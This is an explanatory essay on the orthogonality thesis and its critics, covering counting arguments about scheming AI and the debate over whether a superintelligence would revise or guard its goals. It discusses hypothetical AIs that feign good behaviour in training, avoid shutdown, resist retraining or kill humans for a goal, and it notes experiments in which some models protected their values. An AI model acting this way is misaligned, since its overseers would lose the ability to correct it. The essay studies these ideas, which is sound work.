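# Objections to the Orthogonality Thesis

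## What the orthogonality thesis says and why it was proposed

The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, stated the thesis under that name in 2012.

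The thesis matters to the argument that superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, could threaten human existence. As the philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, this argument assumes that such a system might have morally bad goals. The argument would be much weaker if intelligence guaranteed good goals.

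### The belief that a clever machine would be a good one

Many people have thought that intelligence guarantees good goals. They reason that moral questions have answers, and that a superintelligence would be better than humans at finding answers, so it would find the moral ones and act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, once believed this. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he recalls thinking that a generic superintelligence "was bound to come up with the right answer" about right and wrong. He had overlooked the question of where the machine would get its method for discovering morality if its programmer could not write one into it.

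*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the site Read the Sequences, reconstructs an argument Yudkowsky made in 1997. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any comparison between actions, and one may as well act as if life has a meaning. Humans had failed to find that meaning, so he thought they needed a superintelligence to find it for them. Anyone who feared that the machine would kill everybody had to hold either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the machine could not be wrong. Yudkowsky later found many faults in this argument. The one that bears on orthogonality is his unnoticed assumption that "should" names a kind of pure compulsion, which would bind any mind that worked out what it should do. Without that assumption, a machine might know exactly what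 humans mean by "right" and do something else.

Yudkowsky gave up the view gradually. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he places the final break in or after 2002, though he is unsure of the order of events. He was writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought. Together with human intelligence and natural selection, this gave him three examples of what he called an optimisation process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible. He could now picture such a process as a model that links actions to outcomes and a separate component that ranks the outcomes. Changing the ranking would make the same machinery steer towards different outcomes. He concluded that his old design would have wiped out humanity and left behind generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In a comment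 on the essay, Roko objected that his own mind did not work this way, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become optimisers of this kind. The objection is fair. Yudkowsky's reversal exposed a real error in his earlier reasoning, but his new picture includes a separate component for the goal, which a mind need not have.

Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman argued against the same belief in a 2010 conference paper, "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence". LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki page that Fox helped to write, summarises the argument. People are often kind because they expect a favour in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes misconduct. These incentives work between parties of roughly equal power, and a machine far more intelligent than humans would have little to gain or fear from them. Humans also sometimes come to value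 kindness for its own sake after first practising it for personal advantage, a change that Immanuel Kant described. Fox and Shulman thought this unlikely in a powerful machine, because an agent that replaces its goals usually makes its present goals harder to achieve.

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) discussed a lecture he had heard Fox give. He accepted Fox's practical advice to engineer benevolence carefully rather than wait for it to emerge, but doubted some of the reasoning. Fox had used the human treatment of horses to show how little the strong need to care about the weak, and Cannon replied that the animal rights movement was gaining influence. He also asked whether a machine would count as superintelligent if it destroyed the conditions its goal depended on, or if it could never adjust that goal. The answer depends on what "intelligence"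 means, which Bostrom was careful to specify.

### Bostrom's statement and its limits

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This skill can be called instrumental intelligence because it serves whatever ends the agent has.

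An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it serves another goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, notes that most people take milk from the refrigerator in order to drink it. One can also imagine an agent that simply wants the milk out of the refrigerator, and its task would be hardly any different. The thesis concerns only final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share many instrumental ones, such as staying in existence.

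A utility function puts an agent's goals into numbers. It is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. An agent built on this model compares its possible plans by expected utility:

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here π is a plan, o is a possible outcome, P(o | π) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows the plan, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. For each plan, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the plan with the highest total. If U counts paperclips, a plan with an even chance of making 100 or none scores 50 and beats a plan certain to make 40. The arithmetic would be the same if U counted lives saved.

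An agent with the first of these utility functions is a paperclip maximiser, the standard example in this literature. It wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. It has no curiosity, but it would do scientific research if that led to more paperclips, and it might pretend to be nice for a while for the same reason. It would take people apart for their atoms without any ill will towards them. Bostrom's other examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates the digits of pi for ever.

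Bostrom's "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complex goal. An agent may also need to connect a goal to its decision-making to count as having it, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom regards these as minor qualifications. None of them rules out an intelligent paperclip maximiser, so they give little support to the hope that intelligence brings goodness.

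The philosophical background is David Hume's eighteenth-century theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Someone may believe that giving to charity is good and still keep the money if they have no desire to do good. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could acquire every true belief about morality and remain unmoved, so its moral beliefs alone would not make it behave well.

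Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom gives three ways in which orthogonality could hold without it. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or it may be possible to build an effective optimiser so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human belief or desire. These are only possibilities, but that is enough for a thesis about what could exist in principle.

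Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. Derek Parfit's imaginary man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he can still plan well. The thesis is even compatible with moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, provided that a good planner could fail to grasp them. This argument depends heavily on defining intelligence as planning skill. Bostrom does not refute critics who count wisdom about ends as part of intelligence, but replies that planning skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

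### The arguments in its favour

Bostrom begins by arguing that all human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. Even people who seem as different as Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have brains with nearly the same architecture. Arbital makes the point by counting. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that at least one mind has a given property has that many chances to be true.

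This is weak evidence on its own, because the same reasoning works for any property. It supports the existence of intelligent minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 just as well as it supports the existence of intelligent paperclip maximisers. The Arbital entry includes this objection and answers it using Hume's distinction between statements of fact and statements about what ought to be. How many paperclips a factory will produce is a question of fact, and an agent can answer it without deciding whether paperclips are worth having. Wanting paperclips therefore need not make an agent's predictions less accurate, as a false belief about arithmetic would.

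The argument from paying aliens goes further and supports the strong form of the thesis, which Yudkowsky defends. In this form, an agent that wants something for its own sake is no harder to build or run than the goal itself is to pursue. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and search for a policy that produced many. This would be no harder than other industrial problems, and people would still harvest food. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two questions, so it should be able to answer them equally well. The strong form excludes goals that no payment could make achievable, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

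The argument's weak point is that the paid workers keep their human motives. They make paperclips to get rich, and never have to regard paperclips as the point of their lives. An agent that did regard them that way might need a blind spot to stop it from noticing how pointless its goal was, and the blind spot might make it less intelligent. Arbital says this would make the strong form of the thesis false, as would any special difficulty in keeping the goal or building successors that share it. Defenders reply that an agent has an instrumental reason to protect its present goals from change. The alien example does not settle the question, because the workers' final goals never change.

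Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in the comments on the same page. He thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was "clearly crazy" if it means that an agent with any goal can be nearly as efficient as the best possible agents. If half the efficiency were enough, he would still only call the thesis "very likely". He thought it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. For instance, only goals defined over an agent's own sensory data might stay stable in powerful systems. The strong form could therefore be false in a way that makes AI more dangerous.

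AIXI, an idealised agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, provides a different kind of support. It receives a reward signal along with its observations and follows the pattern of the formula above, with total future reward in place of U. To assign probabilities, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and discards those that conflict with what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The calculation is the same whatever the reward is for. If the signal comes from a paperclip counter, AIXI pursues a high count as skilfully as it would pursue a cure for disease. So, at least for this agent, great intelligence need not lead to benevolence.

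AIXI has two serious limits. No computer can run it, because even unlimited computing power would not be enough. Its goals can also only concern its own sensory data, as a commenter explains under *General purpose intelligence*, a LessWrong posting of the paper discussed next. AIXI with a paperclip counter would aim for a high reading, whether that came from making paperclips or from a broken counter. Giving it the goal of making real diamonds is not easy. Defenders of the thesis can accept this second limit, because they need at least one possible agent for each goal, not a design that accepts every goal. AIXI provides such agents for goals about sensory data, but other goals require other arguments.

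### From AIXI to machines that could exist

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, tried to close the gap between AIXI and real machines. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

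He then moves from AIXI to a thought experiment. A super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G has the task of designing an agent that could exist in our universe and would serve G as well as possible. Its design would be an intelligent, physically possible agent with goal G, even though the designer itself could never exist. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some G even this designer would fail. They must also say that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such an agent, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources could not build one.

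Anyone who denies the thesis must accept these claims, which are strong, as Armstrong says, but the thought experiment doesn't prove them false. It assumes that there is a good design for the super-agent to find, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong adds that a wealthy and determined society could surely pursue G itself, and he counts the society as an intelligent system with that goal. But people who pursue G for a reward or under a threat still want other things, so this example has the same gap as the one about the paying aliens.

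Armstrong then considers which AIs humans could build. If an agent's program contains a separate utility function, its builders can easily replace that function with another. Neural networks and humans have no such separate part, so he looks for other methods. He thinks it reasonable that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal a human has ever had, however bizarre. To go beyond human goals, builders could combine two programs, one that measures progress towards a goal G and punishes failure, and an intelligent one whose main goal is to survive. The result would behave like a person with a gun to their head, who works hard at someone else's aims without becoming less intelligent. More speculatively, builders might take the digital equivalent of a devoted charity worker and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips".

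Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superhuman AI, which he calls convergence and incompleteness. Convergence means that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a few goals. Incompleteness means that there would be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because builders with other goals would have to fail every time, despite knowing of the danger and working to prevent it. He also argues that attaching an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, to a human-level agent with goal G would produce a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore also hold that Oracles are impossible. He admits that his arguments against incompleteness are weaker. He claims to have made the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, but not to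 have proved it.

### Three forms of the thesis

Writers on both sides often use "the orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength, so evidence that refutes one of these claims may not affect another.

| Form | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Somewhere among all possible agents there is a highly intelligent one with the given goal. | A proof that high intelligence and some achievable goal exclude each other |
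| Strong | Such an agent is no harder to build or run than the goal itself is to pursue. | A goal that agents pursue well for pay, but that makes any agent with the same resources less capable once it is the agent's final goal |
| Practical | Knowing that an AI people actually build is intelligent tells us little about its goals. | A regular link, across many builders and methods, between how capable systems are and which goals they have |

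No experiment on existing machines could refute the logical form. Even if a thousand superintelligences were benevolent, some other design could be malevolent, and a single intelligent paperclip maximiser would prove the form true for paperclips. Evidence could count against the strong form, but only if the comparison is fair. A paperclip-making system that performs badly because its builders were careless does not count against it. The practical form is the easiest to challenge because ordinary observation bears on it directly, but the cause of an observed link between intelligence and goals is hard to establish. If developers took the most care over the values of their most capable systems, capability and good values would rise together even if intelligence contributed nothing. The link would still help predict the goals of those developers' systems, but not the goals of a system from a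 less careful builder.

None of the three forms of the thesis implies that a chosen goal would be easy to install. Bostrom says in a footnote that even people who knew how to build a superintelligent agent might find it hard to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. He expects simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to build in than anything like human values. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that they will have to supply good goals themselves, because intelligence will not produce them.

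## Why "possible" does not mean "likely"

The logical form of the thesis establishes that intelligence alone guarantees no particular goal. If a highly intelligent agent can have a harmful final goal, we can't conclude that a machine's goals are good just because it is intelligent. But the logical form is consistent with any answer to how often the systems people build will have harmful goals, from never to always.

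Some people who fear AI make this distinction themselves. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) presents the thesis and then points out that something can be possible without being expected. A species that works towards its own extinction is possible, but natural selection is unlikely to produce one. Marks thinks that training could produce dangerous goals, but argues for this separately.

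The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". In her view, it is trivial as a claim about what is possible and false as a claim about probability. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a post on LessWrong, replies that people have denied the claim about possibility, citing Yudkowsky's early case for building a superintelligence. The reply is correct, but it defends the thesis only as a way to correct that mistake. As a commenter under the post observes, one can accept the thesis and still assign any probability to bad goals.

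### Did the literature blur the two claims?

Critics say that writers on AI risk defend the claim that harmful goals are possible, then talk as if they had shown that such goals are likely. The name of the thesis adds to the confusion, because "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics.

Bostrom carefully limits his definition to "possible agents" and to what "could in principle" be combined. His description of intelligence and goals as axes along which agents "freely vary" does suggest that the two are statistically independent, but he also expected simple goals to be easier to build in, so he did not think all goals were equally likely in practice.

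Armstrong is more ambiguous. He writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". He probably means that few combinations are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that an intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. Convergence, the opposing view he attacks, allows no exceptions, so refuting it would not rule out that nine in ten superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals.

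Arbital's entry avoids the problem by stating that the thesis leaves open what any human researcher would want to build. It draws two practical conclusions, neither of which includes a probability: a nice AI is possible, and an AI that its builders got wrong would not decide to be nice by itself.

The charge therefore applies to some of the wording, but not to the definitions. Later writers were sometimes less careful. A paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues comparing work on resilient foods with work on AI safety cites Bostrom for the statement that the goals of such an intelligence "are essentially arbitrary". Bostrom's arguments do not support that as a prediction.

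### One thousand goals

A small example shows how much the claim about possibility leaves open. Suppose an AI's final goal must be one of 1,000, and 10 of these are safe for humans. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of a safe one is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Now suppose that the developers' training method makes each safe goal 891 times as likely as each unsafe goal:

P(safe) = (10 × 891) / (10 × 891 + 990) = 8,910 / 9,900 = 90%

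An intelligent agent with any of the 1,000 goals is possible in both cases, so the logical form is true in both.

Even the practical form doesn't imply that AI will probably be dangerous. Suppose the training method produces safe goals 90 per cent of the time at every level of capability. Then we can't infer anything about a system's goals from its intelligence, just as the practical form claims, yet nine systems in ten are safe. To predict disaster, we would also have to assume that AI systems' goals are spread widely across the possible goals, or that they cluster among harmful ones.

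A 90 per cent chance of safety would still be alarming if one failure could be catastrophic. If developers built ten such systems and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all ten were safe would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Systems built by similar methods would probably succeed or fail together, which would raise that figure, though not above 90 per cent.

### The strong form as a claim about code length

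The strong form may tell us more about probability. One way to make it precise is to treat it as a claim about the length of computer programs:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

The first term on the right is the number of bits needed to specify the machinery for prediction and planning. The second is the number needed to specify the goal, and the constant covers the code that connects them. This covers only part of the strong form, which also concerns how efficiently the agent runs, and a short program can still be impractically slow.

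Now suppose that programs arise at random and that each extra bit halves a program's probability. This is a prior, meaning a set of probabilities chosen before looking at the evidence, and it resembles the one that AIXI uses for possible environments. If two agents have the same machinery but different goals, A and B, everything except the goals cancels out:

P(A) / P(B) = 2^(length(B) − length(A))

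A goal that takes ten more bits to write down is therefore 1,024 times less likely. In the example with 1,000 goals, if each safe goal is ten bits longer than each unsafe one, the chance of a safe goal falls to about 1 in 100,000. If each safe goal is ten bits shorter, the chance rises to 91 per cent. If human values are complicated and a safe goal would have to include them, we should expect safe goals to be longer and therefore less likely. Together with this prior, the strong form would give a real reason to expect bad goals.

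However, the formula may be wrong, because it assumes that the machinery of intelligence doesn't help specify the goal. A system that had already learned a detailed model of what people want might need only a short instruction pointing to that model to specify its goal. A description of the whole agent would then be much shorter than separate descriptions of its intelligence and goal combined, and some goals would fit some kinds of intelligence better than others. Critics who deny that agents divide neatly into beliefs and values rely partly on such overlaps.

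Training is also very different from drawing a program at random. Developers choose the size and layout of a neural network and give its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, random starting values. They then use gradient descent, which gradually changes the parameters to reduce the network's errors on chosen examples. The outcome depends on the examples, the layout, the starting values and the path the changes take. The prior also doesn't depend on how long a program runs, whereas a network performs a limited amount of computation at each step. Developers also test their systems and retrain those that behave badly. Trained networks do seem to favour simple patterns, but a pattern that is simple for a network may not be short when written as a program.

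### The counting argument

Counting arguments are attempts to estimate a probability without these details. In the usual version, a superintelligent AI will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is a good reason to think that training will produce one of those compatible goals, it probably won't.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discusses a more specific version in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training so that it can later pursue some other goal. An honest system needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. So there are "more" schemers than honest systems among those that score well, and we should expect training to produce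 a schemer, other things being equal.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that learns a general rule must answer new questions correctly, while one that only memorises its training examples can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn the rule, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce memorisers.

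They work this out for a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set contained 992 problems. That leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) assignments that fit it perfectly, and almost all of them give the wrong sum for nearly every other pair. Yet networks trained on this task do learn to add pairs they have not seen.

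A network can represent bad solutions, which fit the training examples but fail on new ones. As evidence, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training instead found a solution that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples, even though many bad solutions lay close to it.

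Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probabilities to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. One draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, and then draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats something different as uniformly random, so a "random" chord, like a "random" goal, has no definite meaning until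 someone specifies the process.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could not have found one, but natural selection does not draw sequences at random.

### Can a better count rescue the argument?

Defenders reply that Belrose and Pope counted input-output rules when they should have counted settings of a network's parameters, because training selects settings, and many different settings can produce the same rule. If a network were simply a file of 8 million bits, a table of memorised answers might fill half of it. The other 4 million bits could take any values, so 2^4,000,000 files would contain the table. A short program for addition might take only 1,000 bits, leaving 7,999,000 free, so 2^7,999,000 files would contain the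 program. Files with the program vastly outnumber files with the table, so this count predicts that networks will learn to add.

This answers the parody, but it also changes the original argument. Simple goals now get far more weight than complicated ones, so the number of bad goals matters much less. One commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay asks what the counting still contributes. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6.

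The same commenter cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues on reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went right instead of seeking it. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. The agent learned the intended goal, even though countless strange goals would still have fitted the training.

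Another commenter gives the best reason to doubt that this will carry over to much more capable systems. The game-playing agent did not know it was in training. A system that knew it was in training and planned far ahead might behave well whatever its goal was, even if that goal was only to make everything black. Good behaviour would then be poor evidence about its goal, and more varied examples might not help. The disagreement is therefore about whether training produces harmful long-term goals before, or along with, the ability to hide them, and counting possible goals cannot settle it.

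Carlsmith prefers a weaker argument, which he admits is "not especially principled". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so unless we have reason to think that training avoids them all, we should take scheming seriously. Defenders compare this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. But even a little information about his tastes would matter more than the number of restaurants, and developers know a good deal about how they train their systems.

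Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their parody doesn't justify this number, because a flaw in an argument for a high probability is not evidence that the probability is low. They also argue that AI systems do not contain a separate slot for a goal, and that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is relevant evidence about training, but a general tendency is not enough to establish odds of one in a thousand.

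In a discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one defender of counting puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10^9999, then raises it to about 20 per cent for a network that has first learned from a large body of data, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. These numbers are admittedly invented, but almost all of the final estimate comes from beliefs about training rather than from the count. The essay's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author adds that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that selects as reliably for AI that doesn't kill people.

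In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods would give a powerful AI preferences very different from those of humans. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that could be tested against data. The objection is right about the kind of evidence needed, because a claim about what training produces needs support from the results of actual training.

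### If goals and intelligence develop together

A system's goals and abilities may develop together, although the argument so far has treated the goal as something that training picks from a list, separately from the system's abilities. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. But it denies that we should expect an intelligence that can reflect on itself and repeatedly improve itself to stay bound to a crude goal it acquired in training. On this view, the pressures that make a system more capable also affect its goals.

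Social skill is a possible example. Suppose having some real sense of social responsibility made it much easier to predict how people treat each other. Developers who trained a system for social skill would then tend to get the motive as well. An equally skilled system without the motive would still be possible, so the logical form would still hold. But that system would be harder to build, which would count against the strong form. A system's social skill would also be evidence about its goals, which would count against the practical form. Nobody has shown that social skill works this way. Human manipulators often understand other people well while caring little about them, although even they may have some social instincts.

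The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the practical form of the thesis. In a remark quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, he says that anyone who accepts it cannot see education and knowledge as ways to improve people morally. This conclusion is hasty, because education might improve people by helping them act on a concern for others that they already have. A machine without that concern might learn the same facts and become no kinder.

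Like the strong form, the practical form could be false in a way that makes AI more dangerous, for instance if the training that made systems more capable also made them want power for its own sake.

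## Would an intelligent agent revise a crude goal? The Go-playing superintelligence

Even if training leaves a powerful machine with a crude goal, the machine might think about the goal, decide it is a poor one and replace it. People sometimes do this, and a superintelligence should be better at thinking than they are. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) use this idea in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* to argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI is unsound.

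### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise needs general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including reflection on one's own goals. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, the planning skill Bostrom had in mind. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, as in "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark." Adding that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't help, because the thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's intelligence,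 and the other parts might still affect its goals.

On Müller and Cannon's account, the first premise needs more than instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games far better than any human, but they threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. Warnings about AI describe machines that do consider more than their immediate task. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, for example, imagined a chess computer that realises it could play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. To realise this, it has to consider what matters outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding which problem to solve and may give up a battle to win the war. They count the general's ability to move between problems as part of general intelligence.

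The alternative is to use general intelligence in the second premise. The thesis is then that a machine able to reflect on its goals could still have any goal. Müller and Cannon doubt this, because a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up. They offer defenders of the thesis four options: intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, they can but would not, they would reflect but never revise their goals, or they would revise them but not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

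The human example shows that a general intelligence can revise a crude goal, but not that every one must, so it does not refute the logical form of the thesis. The case for risk also requires less than the critics' version of it, because a machine that could escape human control and could keep a harmful goal is already a risk.

### What the Go player could think about

To show how odd the usual picture is, Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. They list 14 thoughts it might have. On the usual picture, the machine can arrive at the first four:

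- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

The superintelligence supposedly cannot arrive at the other ten, including that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary, because a machine that can work out that a bank robbery is relevant to a board game should also be able to consider whether winning matters.

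In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a thought can be "accessible" to a machine in two senses. It is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can, so all 14 thoughts are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false.

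Häggström applies this to one of the ten thoughts, that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" means utility for the machine, and the machine cares only about winning at Go, the thought is false, because killing everyone without changing the number of games won would have zero utility. If "negative utility" instead means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine could agree with the thought and still not care.

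So there is a reason for dividing the thoughts into these two groups. The first four are about how to win more games, whereas most of the other six would influence only an agent that already wanted something besides winning. One of the six, "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones", does seem to be in the wrong group. It could be useful to the Go player, since an agent with conflicting goals may undo its own work. Defenders of the thesis don't need to deny that the machine could believe it.

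Häggström also goes through the four options. A superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever humans can. It would act on its goals, because AI researchers use the word "goal" for whatever a system acts to achieve. It would often think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is part of planning. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question and may depend on its design. The remaining option is that it would reflect on its goal without revising it, which Häggström thinks is what would normally happen.

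### Gandhi and the pill

His reason is that an agent needs a standard in order to compare two goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It has not switched yet, so it still judges its options by how many paperclips they produce, and it will normally find that

Σₒ P(o | keep) × U(o) > Σₒ P(o | switch) × U(o)

where U counts paperclips. This is the formula for expected utility, applied to the choice between keeping the goal and switching. The same U appears on both sides. The value of ecosystems appears on neither, because the agent does not yet care about them.

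Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Gandhi. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some if he took it, even though he would be happy with his new desires afterwards. This instrumental reason for an agent to protect its present final goals from change is known as goal-content integrity. A machine with a harmful goal would have the same reason to refuse a pill that would make it kind.

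All of this reasoning is instrumental. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal or other, so he thinks both premises can use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense and the argument is valid. The Go player's ability to think beyond the board is then instrumental, because it helps the machine to win. Müller and Cannon could still call this ability "general", but they would need to show that it brings a tendency to revise final goals, and thinking of a bank robbery as a way to win a game does not show that.

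Some philosophers deny that rational agents must protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail, at any time, to do what the goals it has then require. Before the change, it can fully pursue the old goal. Afterward, it no longer has that goal, so it cannot be failing to pursue it.

A reply quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the paper is that AI systems may well have preferences of this kind:

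E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ represents the agent's present values, and E is the expected value. The agent uses its present values to judge every later state, including those in which it would have different values. It will therefore rank abandoning its goal below keeping it, whether or not abandoning it would be irrational. An agent that cared only about the present moment would not have this reason to keep its goal. An agent that judged each later state by the values it would have by then would not have it either, and might swap a difficult goal for an easy one. Southan, Ward and Semler may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent with far-reaching goals would still tend to protect them.

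Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are selected at random. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that such agents are biased towards preserving their desires but not guaranteed to do so. In experiments since 2025, a few language models have acted in ways that would protect their values from retraining, but most of those tested have not.

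### Does the reply assume a fixed goal?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow goal and see that preserving ecosystems was better by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply works best for an agent that has a single final goal and knows exactly what that goal is.

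He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. It also makes it impossible to test the claim that agents keep their final goals. Whenever a machine changed its mind, one could say its real goal had allowed for the change all along. We could then never tell in advance whether a machine making paperclips would go on making them.

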